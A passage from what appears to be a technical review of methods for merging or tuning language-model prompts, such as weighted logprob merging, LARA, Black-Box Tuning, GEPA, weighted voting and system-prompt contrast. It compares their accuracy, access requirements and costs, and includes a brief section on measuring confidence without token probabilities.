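In another test, 70% of the demonstrations came from a different task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 76.44% to 68.49% with the single prompt, but only from 81.33% to 80.19% with learned weights. The relevant demonstrations had an average weight of 0.0127 and the irrelevant ones −0.0019. The small drop with learned weights suggests that much of their accuracy probably comes from the thousands of labelled tweets used to learn them.

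The prompts also seem to work better together. With 90 prompts of one demonstration each, learned weights reached 83.35%. Keeping only the 30 prompts with the highest weights cut this to 74.33%, below the score of a single prompt with 30 demonstrations. You'd expect this drop if the prompts mostly correct each other's errors, and it means a high weight alone doesn't identify a good demonstration.

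### A fairer comparison

The comparison is uneven because the single prompt and the vote used 30 labelled tweets, while the learned weights used nearly 12,000. Hong and colleagues also ran a version with few labels, and there the learned weights overtook the single prompt at around 20 labelled tweets, split between demonstrations and weight learning. That count excludes the validation tweets that their general procedure uses to choose the final weights.

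The experiments also included a baseline that uses the training labels but no probabilities. It draws 30 random subsets of the demonstrations, puts each in a single prompt, and keeps the subset that does best on the training set. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other methods on all seven classification datasets. Voting and merging use one demonstration per prompt.

| Dataset | All 30 in one prompt | Best of 30 random subsets | Voting | Equal weights | Learned weights |
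| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive (tweets) | 76.44 | 77.88 | 73.21 | 73.37 | 81.33 |
| Hate (tweets) | 53.54 | 58.09 | 58.51 | 59.12 | 63.45 |
| SST2 (positive or negative sentences) | 95.46 | 95.76 | 94.06 | 94.17 | 94.79 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.43 | 86.57 | 75.38 | 77.26 | 79.93 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 80.63 | 82.13 | 79.42 | 79.46 | 82.66 |
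| PAWS (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 78.12 | 78.88 | 64.97 | 65.29 | 79.50 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 89.08 | 89.99 | 88.98 | 88.66 | 90.11 |
| Mean | 80.0 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 |

The pattern from Offensive holds on other datasets. Equal-weight merging beats voting by 0.4 points on average, and learned weights add about five more. The pattern is clearest on PAWS, where voting scores 64.97%, equal weights 65.29% and learned weights 79.50%. But the single prompt already scores 78.12% on PAWS, so most of the gain from learned weights there only recovers accuracy lost by splitting the demonstrations.

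The random-subset search comes within half a point of learned weights on average. Using ten groups of three demonstrations instead of thirty groups of one raises the learned weights' mean to 82.4%, which widens the gap to about one point. Someone with text-only access could run this search, and once they have found a subset, each new question needs one model call instead of ten or thirty. Learned weights still lead on the two tweet datasets, by 3.5 points on Offensive and 5.4 on Hate. Access to probabilities therefore does seem to improve accuracy, but on most of these tasks by much less than the comparison with voting suggests.

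### The missing baseline

Hong and colleagues compared weighted merging with an unweighted vote. They didn't test a weighted vote, so the comparison can't show how much of any difference came from the weights and how much from the probabilities.

Weighted voting needs only answers and an estimate of each voter's accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that the best rule for two labels, assuming that voters err independently, gives a voter with accuracy p the weight log(p / (1 − p)). An accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 1.39, 60% gives 0.41, and 30% gives −0.85. The negative weight means that a prompt that is usually wrong counts against its own answer, and this also works without probabilities. If all voters are equally accurate, a plain majority vote is best, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also shows.

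Thirty prompts to the same model don't err independently. The natural fix is a logistic regression on the votes, with a constant term to correct any general lean towards one label. This could remove some, but not all, of the bias that the learned weights seem to remove. In the example above, A and B vote "offensive" for both tweets, so their votes can't distinguish the tweets, while the logprobs separate them perfectly. Hong and colleagues could easily check how often this happens with real tweets, since the predictions they computed already contain the votes.

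Learning weights of either kind on this scale is expensive for anyone who pays per query. Running 30 prompts on each of the 11,886 remaining training tweets takes about 357,000 predictions. Because the model doesn't change, the researchers could store these predictions and reuse them, so every pass after the first costs almost nothing.

### Tasks where learned weights didn't help

On RTE, learned weights scored 6.5 points lower than the single prompt. Hong and colleagues suggest that RTE's known instability caused this. But the single prompt's standard deviation across seeds was only 1.3 points, and the learned weights' score fell steadily as the groups got smaller, from 84.12% with five groups to 79.93% with thirty. The model may do better on this task when the examples are all in one prompt.

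Learned weights also made no significant difference when the model had to write an answer. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, a single prompt with 12 demonstrations scored 61.83%. Learned weights scored 63.20% with six groups and 62.14% with twelve, but variation between seeds was large enough to account for both differences. On NQ-open, which asks factual questions about a retrieved document, single prompts scored between 40.07% and 40.58%, and learned weights reached 40.86% using 96 demonstrations. This isn't surprising if the weights mainly correct a bias towards one label, because written answers don't come from a fixed set of labels.

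Learned weights helped on NQ-open when the demonstrations were bad. Hong and colleagues replaced the answers in up to ten of twelve demonstrations with a random choice of "yes", "no", "foo" or "bar". The single prompt's accuracy fell sharply, while the learned weights kept accuracy roughly stable. With ten bad demonstrations, the average weight was 0.64 for the two sound ones and −0.03 for the bad ones.

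To test whether top-k access would be enough, Hong and colleagues repeated two experiments with only the 40 highest logits at each position. Accuracy on Offensive fell from 81.33% to 79.81%, still well above the single prompt's accuracy, and GSM8K hardly changed (62.14% and 62.26%). These results are encouraging, but Hong and colleagues simulated the restriction on the same open model, and the interface in Huang and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini test returned only 20 values.

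### Turning up a system prompt

Negative weights can also control behaviour. If you tell a chat model to play a six-year-old and ask for the melting point of iron, it may answer "1,538 degrees Celsius", because its training as a helpful assistant outweighs the instruction. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen the instruction by running the model under two system prompts. One is the target prompt ("you are six years old") and the other a default ("you are a helpful assistant"). At each token they compute

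softmax(z_target + α (z_target − z_default))

where z stands for the logits under each prompt. The difference in brackets is what the target prompt changes, and α, which they call system prompt strength, is how much of it to add again. In the terms of the product rule, the target prompt has a weight of 1 + α and the default prompt a weight of −α. Setting α to 1 therefore gives weights of 2 and −1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary generation.

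They tested this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's Olmo families. They used five benchmarks. IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions about format and length. Another gives the model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and counts how often it refuses questions outside that role. The other three test how well the model plays a strong or weak student on maths problems, adopts a persona's opinions, and writes at the reading level of a given age. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

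| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions followed, strict scoring (%) | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Questions within the role answered (%) | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Questions outside the role refused (%) | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| Disguised questions outside the role refused (%) | 1.4 | 15.4 | 30.4 |
| Maths accuracy as a weak student (%; should be low) | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
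| Maths accuracy as a strong student (%; should be high) | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Shift towards a persona's opinions (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Distance from the target reading level (school grades) | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.39 |

The method changes behaviour a lot. When prompted to act as a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of the maths problems at α = 0, but only 11% at α = 2.

But the side effects are larger than the paper's text suggests. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of legitimate questions stays stable or rises as α increases. Their main results show it falling for all five models, and by more than half for Llama at α = 2. Some of the off-topic refusals may therefore reflect a tendency to refuse questions of any kind.

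They got a much better result by replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, in which an overly helpful assistant answers everything regardless of its role. With this contrast and α = 3, Llama's refusals of off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 62.8%, and it still answered 96.2% of legitimate ones. The improvement did not extend to disguised off-topic questions. Llama refused only 4.8% of these, and the other four models refused fewer than they had without the contrast.

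On IFEval, the gain at α = 1 ranged from 1.1 to 8.5 points. Dong and colleagues report an average of 5.2, but the five results in their table average 3.1, and Llama accounts for more than half of the total gain. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no contrast.

Rewording a prompt requires only text access, but it worked less well than contrast when Dong and colleagues tried five wordings of the IFEval instructions on Qwen-2.5-7B. Without contrast, accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8%, and a version that added emphasis did no better than the original list. With α = 1, accuracy ranged from 65.0% to 68.6%, so even the worst wording with contrast beat the best one without it.

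*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) tested a similar contrast on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a smaller advantage over editing the prompt. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the system prompt. The contrast raised the average score from 3.25 to 3.68 and roughly doubled the time per token. Putting asterisks around the system prompt raised the score to 3.56 without the extra time. But the asterisks don't always help, and on IFEval they lowered the same model's accuracy from 31.5% to 28.4%.

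Kim and colleagues also limit the choice at each step to the ten most likely tokens under the system prompt. This keeps the negative weight from promoting tokens that the model almost never produces. It also reduces the number of logits the method needs per step. An outsider with top-k access might get most of them, though some of the ten tokens could be missing from the top-k list under the neutral prompt.

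### Merging tokens and merging whole answers

All the experiments on written answers so far merge predictions one token at a time. Chan and colleagues show that the result can be quite different from merging the probabilities of whole answers. They gave GPT-2, a small, old open model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions by multiplying the two predictions at each token, then scored each completion in two ways. The token-level score renormalises the product after each token, while the string-level score multiplies the two probabilities of the whole completion and normalises only once.

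As a check, they computed the probability of each completion after "My favorite physicist and author is". The string-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero. Token-level merging gave too much probability to phrases like "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that under both prompts, the answer starts with "a" 10% of the time and with "Carl" 2% of the time, and that the prompts have no other first token in common. Multiplying gives 0.01 for "a" and 0.0004 for "Carl", so after renormalising, "a" has a probability of 96%. Now suppose that "Carl" is always followed by "Sagan" under both prompts, while after "a" the two prompts agree on the rest of the answer only 1% of the time. For whole answers, the products are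 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for everything that starts with "a" and 0.0004 for "Carl Sagan", which gives "Carl Sagan" 80%. Token-level merging picks "a" before the prompts start to disagree, and renormalising at each later token then stops that disagreement from lowering the probability of the answers that start with "a".

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects this by tracking how much the prompts disagree. The program writes several answers in parallel, called particles, and draws each token from the token-level product. Each time it renormalises, it multiplies the particle's weight by the sum it divided by, which is small if the prompts disagree. When the weights become very uneven, it drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. In the example, a particle that starts with "a" has its weight multiplied by 0.01 on average, and one that starts with "Carl" by 1, which restores the 80%.

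With enough particles, this method samples from the string-level product as accurately as you like, but with few it may never generate the right answer. If you used ten particles in the example, they would all start with "a" about two times in three, and reweighting them could not then produce "Carl".

Chan and colleagues tested the method with ten particles and two prompts per task on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They used 100 questions from each dataset and measured the probability the merged distribution gave to correct answers. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the better prompt, then that of the product with equal weights.

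| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Producing valid JSON | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| Primary-school maths (GSM8K) | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

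The product beat the better prompt in 8 of the 15 cases and the average of the two prompts in 14, so merging is mainly useful to someone who doesn't know which prompt is better. The largest gain, for Phi on maths, is probably weak evidence about reasoning. Phi scored 15.4% and 5.3% with the separate prompts, which is so low for a model of its size that the format of its answers was more likely the cause.

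On word sorting with Phi, merging whole answers with sequential Monte Carlo scored 28.5%, while merging token by token scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt alone. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. More generally, accuracy under the product rule tended to rise with the first few particles and level off at around ten. Dropping and copying particles made almost no difference, so the gain comes from weighting them. A simpler program could therefore generate ten merged answers independently and weight them at the end. Ten particles took Llama 4.6 seconds per JSON question, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single prompt.

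The averaging rule can't beat the better prompt on Chan and colleagues' measure. If an answer is equally likely to come from either prompt, its chance of being correct is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. This matters for an outsider with text-only access because averaging is the only rule they can easily apply to whole answers.

But the limit applies to a randomly drawn answer, not to the most common one. If two prompts each give the correct answer 40% of the time and a different wrong answer 60% of the time, their average gives the correct answer 40% and each wrong answer 30%. A vote over many samples from both prompts then gets the question right, even though each prompt on its own favours a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues compared their method with single prompts and other ways of merging probabilities, but they too left out such a vote, which needs only text output.

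### The models outsiders can test

All the models in these experiments have open weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The researchers used open models because they needed logits and had to make the model continue the same text under several prompts. Outsiders can't run these experiments on a closed frontier model that allows neither, and Chan and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to such models or to models trained for reasoning.

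Results across model sizes don't show whether stronger models would gain more or less. Hong and colleagues repeated the Offensive experiment on three sizes of Llama 2. Learned weights beat the single prompt by 6 points at 7 billion parameters, 17 at 13 billion and 13 at 70 billion, with no sign of the gain shrinking as models grow. On the smallest model, equal weights did as well as learned ones (79.35% and 79.16%), unlike with Llama 3. Dong and colleagues suggest that models with lower starting accuracy gain most from contrast on IFEval, but Qwen-2.5-7B started lowest and gained only 1.2 points. A stronger model might already follow its system prompt so well that contrast adds little, or it might respond to the contrast more precisely. The developers of closed models could test this, since they have the logits.

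## Experiments on tuning a model without gradients or probabilities

An outsider with text-only access can't merge predictions with the product rule, even if black-box optimisation could find the weights without gradients. They would still need logprobs to compute the merged distribution for every token of every new answer. They have to tune something else, such as the wording of the prompt, the choice of prompt for each question, or the weight of each prompt's vote.

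### LARA

LARA, the merging method of Huang and colleagues, tunes without gradients but still uses logprobs. It splits 32 demonstrations into groups of 2, 4 or 8 and gives each group its own prompt. To avoid needing more labels, it divides the groups into two halves and tests the weights of each half on the examples in the other.

The search uses CMA-ES, a kind of evolution strategy, to draw candidate sets of weights from a normal distribution. For each candidate, it merges the predictions and computes the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative logprobs of the correct answers, so lower is better. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, reshapes the spread to match them, and draws again, for up to 20 rounds. LARA runs the search for all three group sizes and keeps the size with the lowest cross-entropy.

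The binary variant, B-LARA, allows only weights of 0 and 1, so it either includes or excludes each group. It starts with a random selection, flips each weight with a small probability, and keeps the new selection if the cross-entropy is no higher.

Neither search needs many model calls, because a program can store the logprobs and reuse them for every set of weights. With 32 demonstrations and all three group sizes, there are 448 combinations of a prompt and a test example.

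Huang and colleagues argue that the loss isn't differentiable, because changing the weights can change which tokens the model generates later, so they avoid gradients. But if the loss is computed on the known correct answer, as in Hong and colleagues' training, the gradient with respect to the weights exists and requires only logprobs. So LARA's gradient-free search doesn't reduce the access an outsider needs.

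Huang and colleagues tested three open models on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each voting figure is the best result from three group sizes.

| Method | BBH, Llama-3.1-8B | BBH, Gemma-7B | BBH, Mistral-7B | MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, Gemma-7B | MMLU, Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 32 in one prompt | 45.64 | 37.08 | 42.91 | 65.63 | 61.44 | 62.84 |
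| Majority vote | 45.23 | 40.44 | 44.49 | 67.09 | 65.18 | 63.61 |
| LARA | 47.46 | 41.77 | 44.77 | 66.54 | 64.36 | 63.93 |
| B-LARA | 47.69 | 42.75 | 45.03 | 67.80 | 65.56 | 64.12 |

B-LARA beat the single prompt by 2.9 points on average and the vote by only 1.2, so voting, which needs only text output, provides more than half of the gain. On two other datasets, with dozens of labels and 164 or 224 demonstrations, B-LARA beat the best vote by 0.4 to 3.6 points. It also beat a white-box method, which modifies the model's hidden states, by 0.1 to 1.8 points on BBH and MMLU.

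In the abstract of the March 2026 conference version, Huang and colleagues write that both variants outperform all baselines. In their 2024 results, only B-LARA does. On MMLU with Llama, LARA even did worse than merging with equal weights, which scored 67.2% to 67.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that 20 rounds are too few to search over continuous weights, and that restricting the weights to 0 and 1 also prevents overfitting.

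In their BBH test with GPT-4o-mini, the single prompt scored 53.17%, LARA 56.06% and B-LARA 57.41%. They reported no voting result for this model, so we can't tell how much of the gain needed the logprobs.

When Hong and colleagues reran LARA on their own seven classification datasets, it scored below the single prompt on all of them, averaging 76.7% against 80.0%. Merging with equal weights averaged about the same as LARA, though LARA scored almost eight points higher on PAWS and more than nine points lower on Hate.

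The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks and settings differ. Hong and colleagues used the original code, but with 30 prompts of one demonstration each, a group size that LARA's main experiments didn't include. They doubled the number of rounds to 40 and gave the search 90 separate labelled examples. A shortage of labels probably isn't the whole explanation, since their own method needed only about 20 to overtake the single prompt on Offensive. A rerun with groups of two, four and eight demonstrations would help explain the difference.

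### Black-Box Tuning

An older method needs logits only during tuning. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) tuned a soft prompt, a list of vectors that takes the place of words at the start of the input. They used RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks. To classify a film review, for instance, the model reads the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the program compares the logits of "great" and "bad".

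The soft prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 in all, which is far too many for an evolution strategy. Earlier work had found that adjusting a few hundred numbers is often enough to adapt a large model, provided a random projection spreads them over all its parameters. Sun and colleagues therefore searched over only 500 numbers. In each round, CMA-ES proposed 20 lists of 500 numbers. A fixed random matrix turned each list into 51,200 numbers, which the program added to a starting prompt. For each resulting prompt, the service ran the model on all the training examples and returned the logits, and the program used them to compute the cross-entropy. The limit was 8,000 calls, or 400 rounds. With 16 training examples per label, a two-label task took about 256,000 predictions.

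Black-Box Tuning averaged 73.0% over seven tasks, compared with 62.6% for the handwritten template alone and 59.4% for demonstrations in the context. Fine-tuning the whole model reached 78.9%. The paper's abstract says that Black-Box Tuning surpasses fine-tuning, but that claim relies on a second version, which averaged 83.9%. For the three tasks with pairs of sentences, the second version started from a soft prompt already trained on a large public dataset. On one of these tasks, SNLI, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 83.8%. The public dataset covers the same kind of task as SNLI, so most of that gain probably comes from the public dataset's labels.

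Black-Box Tuning doesn't work through a text interface, because the service has to accept vectors as input and return logits for the score. Sun and colleagues tried using accuracy as the score, which can be computed from text alone, but it worked much worse than cross-entropy. With 32 training examples, accuracy changes only when at least one predicted label changes, so most small changes to the prompt get the same score.

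Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) fits a statistical model to a small sample of the large model's outputs and uses the statistical model's estimates to train a small proxy model. This raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 86.9% with 1.38% of the API calls that an earlier proxy method needed. InstructZero, a 2023 method that *CBP-Tuning* (2025) describes, also searches over vectors, but it feeds them to an open model. The open model turns them into a written instruction for the closed model, which then only has to accept text.

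### Having a language model rewrite the prompt

Most recent methods use a language model to write better prompts instead of using vectors. OPRO, an early example, gives a model the prompts tried so far with their scores, has it write a new one meant to score higher, scores the new prompt on labelled questions, and adds it to the list.

A score doesn't show why a prompt failed. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, also shows the rewriting model what went wrong:

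1. Run the starting prompt on a validation set and record its score on each question.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, run it on a few training questions, and collect the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show all this to a language model, which writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few questions. If it does better, run it on the validation set and add it to the pool.
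5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 2, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that are unbeaten on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, while always picking the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

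Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. It used 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task, and a single run can involve several model calls. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, the average rose from 53.0% to 65.2%. The largest gain was from 38% to 69% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, which changes the weights, gained only 3.7 points with 24,000 runs per task, although it did better than GEPA on competition maths.

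Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. These prompts raised its score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An outsider could therefore do most of the tuning on a cheap open model and pay for only a few calls to the closed one.

GEPA uses most of its runs for validation, which makes it a poor choice for small budgets. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six optimisers 250 calls each. They tested them on seven benchmarks and five open models, with three runs for each pairing of benchmark and model. Every run started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They counted calls to the model being tuned but not calls to the model rewriting the prompts. The table shows four of the six optimisers.

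| Optimiser | Mean score (%) | Runs that changed the prompt (of 105) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting prompt) | 59.0 | |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 15 |
| MIPROv2 (searches over instructions and demonstrations) | 61.0 | 105 |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 80 |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 91 |

GEPA often used up its calls before it could select a better prompt, and returned the original. BudgetAPO is Liu and colleagues' own method, built for budgets of this size. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 questions to measure σ, the standard deviation of the score across questions. It then fixes a test set of (σ/0.10)² questions, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, aiming for a standard error of about ten points. In each round, a language model sees up to three questions that the current prompt got wrong and writes two new prompts. BudgetAPO runs both on the test set and keeps a new prompt if it scores higher.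 A budget of 250 calls allows 11 rounds with 10 test questions or 4 rounds with 25.

A standard error of ten points is larger than most of the gains being measured. Testing every prompt on the same questions cancels some of the noise, but chance still affects the results. About 13% of the prompts that BudgetAPO rewrote scored more than a point below the starting prompt on new questions.

With larger budgets, it is hard to tell which optimiser is best. In *PrefPO* (2026), the paper's own method averaged 0.875 over nine tasks, compared with 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA. *FAPO* (2026) reports that its method beat GEPA in 9 of 12 comparisons in which both changed only the prompts.

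The content of the rewritten prompt also matters. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8% in a single run. Part of the gain came from telling the model how the benchmark wanted answers written, for example as exact values instead of decimals. That helps users who need that format, but it doesn't make the model better at maths. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a software agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It filled up with lessons about individual training tasks and transferred badly to new ones.

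### Routing each question to one of several prompts

A single prompt may not suit every question in a task. Suppose prompt A is right on 80% of one half of the questions and 40% of the other half, and prompt B is the reverse. Each scores 60% overall, but sending each question to the prompt that does better on its half would score 80%. The averaging rule with fixed weights can't do this, because a prompt's weight doesn't change from question to question.

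Wang, An and colleagues (2024) built such a router in *One Prompt is not Enough*. They use a separate embedding model to turn each demonstration into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings sit close together, and group nearby demonstrations into clusters. Each cluster becomes a prompt with its own instruction. A language model drafts candidate instructions for a cluster from the demonstrations in the other clusters, so that the instruction can supply what the cluster's own examples lack. The program sends each validation question to the nearest cluster and picks the instruction that works best on that cluster's questions. A new question also goes to the nearest cluster and needs only one model call.

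If the clusters split 100 validation questions among them and each tries 20 instructions on its share, the search takes 2,000 calls, however many clusters there are. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and report an average win rate of 81% against earlier methods. A win rate measures how often a method does better, but not by how much.

### Tuning five vote weights

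Weighted voting is the text-only method most similar to LARA. Suppose you have five prompts that label tweets as offensive or neutral, and 100 labelled tweets that appear in none of the prompts. Running every prompt on every tweet takes 500 calls. Trying a new set of weights then takes no more calls, because the program only recounts the stored votes. Rewriting a prompt takes new calls for every version.

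The program doesn't need an evolution strategy either. Different weights can give the same voting rule. For example, weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 always give the same result as weights of 2.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If you ignore weights that can produce ties, five prompts have only 81 different voting rules with weights of zero or more, and 1,882 if negative weights are allowed. A program can score them all in well under a second.

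Choosing between an equal vote and a weighted one is harder. Suppose prompt A is right 85% of the time and the other four are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors. An equal vote is then right 82.7% of the time, and giving A a weight of 3 raises this to 86.4%. On a sample of only 100 tweets, the two rules disagree on about 15, and the expected difference of 3.7 points has a standard error of 3.9. The weighted vote would score lower than the equal vote about 14% of the time. You'd need about 440 labelled tweets, and 2,200 calls, for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

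Picking the best of 81 rules adds to the problem, because the winner was probably lucky on these 100 tweets. It is safer to estimate each prompt's accuracy from the same votes and use the log(p / (1 − p)) weights from the previous section. With the true accuracies, these weights are 1.73 for A and 0.62 for the others, which give the same decisions as weights of 3 and 1. Real prompts to one model share errors, so the accuracies in this example are optimistic. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested learned vote weights, so the real gain is unknown.

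### Having a model merge written answers

Voting doesn't work when the answers are paragraphs, because no two will match. An outsider can instead collect one answer from each prompt, put them all into a new prompt along with the question, and ask a model to write a final answer. With five prompts, this takes six calls per question.

The basic version needs no tuning, but GEPA could improve the merging prompt. Each run would then take six calls, unless the outsider stores the five answers to each training question. The outsider can reuse these answers as long as the five prompts stay the same.

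Like a vote, this method ignores how close each prompt's decision was. But the merging model can detect mistakes in each answer's reasoning, which a weighted sum of logprobs can't do. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested this method, and Chan and colleagues didn't test it in their work on merging whole answers.

### How the substitutes compare with merging logprobs

| What the outsider tunes | Access while tuning | Access when answering | Calls per new question |
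| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights on logprobs (LARA) | Logprobs | Logprobs, plus prefilling or raw-text input for longer answers | One per prompt, for each token |
| Soft prompt (Black-Box Tuning) | Logits and vector input | Vector input | One |
| Wording of the prompt | Text | Text | One |
| One prompt per cluster | Text and an embedding model | Text and an embedding model | One |
| Vote weights | Text | Text | One per prompt |
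| Prompt for merging written answers | Text | Text | One per prompt, plus one |

GEPA's gains of 10 to 12 points can't be meaningfully compared with B-LARA's gain of 3, because their starting prompts were too different. GEPA started from very short instructions, one of which simply told the model to take a question and a summary and produce a search query. B-LARA's gain was on top of a prompt that already had 32 demonstrations.

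None of these experiments compares an optimised prompt with merged logprobs on the same task and model. Huang et al. and Hong et al. didn't test GEPA or OPRO, and Agrawal et al. and Liu et al. didn't test merging or voting. Wang et al. and Huang et al. both used BBH, but with different models. The closest comparison is in Hong et al., where a search over random subsets of demonstrations, which needs only text, came within about a point of learned weights.

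A fair test could use one open model and the Offensive dataset, and give every method the same labelled tweets and the same number of calls. It should also include merging with prompts that GEPA has already improved. The learned weights on Offensive seem to work mainly by correcting the model's bias towards one label, and a rewritten instruction alone might correct much of that bias. If so, merging would add little to a well-tuned prompt.

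## Experiments on measuring confidence and rare outputs without probabilities

People merge and tune models to improve their answers. Evaluators instead measure how many test questions an existing model gets right, how confident it is in each answer, and how often it does something it shouldn't. Each of these measurements can use token probabilities or text alone, and the two methods don't always give the same result.

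### Two ways to score a test question

In likelihood scoring, the evaluator reads the probability the model gives each candidate answer and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model write an answer and grade that.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions. To test grammar, they checked whether the model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", and also asked it which sentence was better English. Other tests covered predicting the next word of a sentence and choosing between a plausible and an implausible ending, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an archer releasing an interview. They used three Flan-T5 models and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series,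 all from 2022 or earlier.

Hu and Levy found that reading a model's probabilities nearly always gave a better score than asking it questions. The results of the two methods also correlated less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still answer wrongly when asked about it, so they conclude that a wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

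Even their questions relied on probabilities, because they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of letting the model write. An outsider with text-only access could mostly reproduce this at temperature zero. Comparing the sentences themselves is harder. With prefilling or raw-text input, the outsider could sample the word after "Every child" a thousand times and count "has" and "have", but this becomes impractical when both words are rare or the sentences differ in many places.

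Later studies of chat models favour scoring the written answer. The usual form of likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. But a chat model may reply "My answer is C". Suppose "My" has a probability of 97%, "A" 1.5% and "C" 1%. Likelihood scoring then records "A", although the model writes "C". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent what such models write, and depend more on the prompt's format than written answers do. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers generally scored better than first-token answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

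These findings are compatible with Hu and Levy's. How a model phrases its replies affects the probability of a letter in first position but not the probability of a whole sentence. For questions with a right answer, text is therefore a good substitute for probabilities and often the better measure. It generally can't replace them for researchers who want to know which of two given sentences is more likely under a model.

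Software that tests a service without logprobs has to find the answer in the written reply. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) built a framework for their experiments in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that does this with a follow-up prompt, which extracts the final number or asks whether the reply accepts a given option. This adds a model call, and extraction can fail. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the program extracted GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence for only 3 of 50 competition maths questions.

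### Three sources of confidence

A good confidence score should be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The score should also separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its wrong answers and 99.9% to its right ones has a perfect AUROC but is poorly calibrated.

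The score can come from the answer's token probability, from a number or phrase the model states when asked, or from agreement among repeated samples. For free text, agreement requires grouping the samples by meaning. Semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples with meaning c. If ten samples split seven, two and one between three meanings, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is 0. *SENECA* (2026) distinguishes this counting version, which needs only text, from a version that uses the logprobs of the sampled answers. Counting tends to give too low a value, because a meaning with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests corrections for this by comparing estimates from 10 samples with a reference that uses 100 samples and the model's probabilities.

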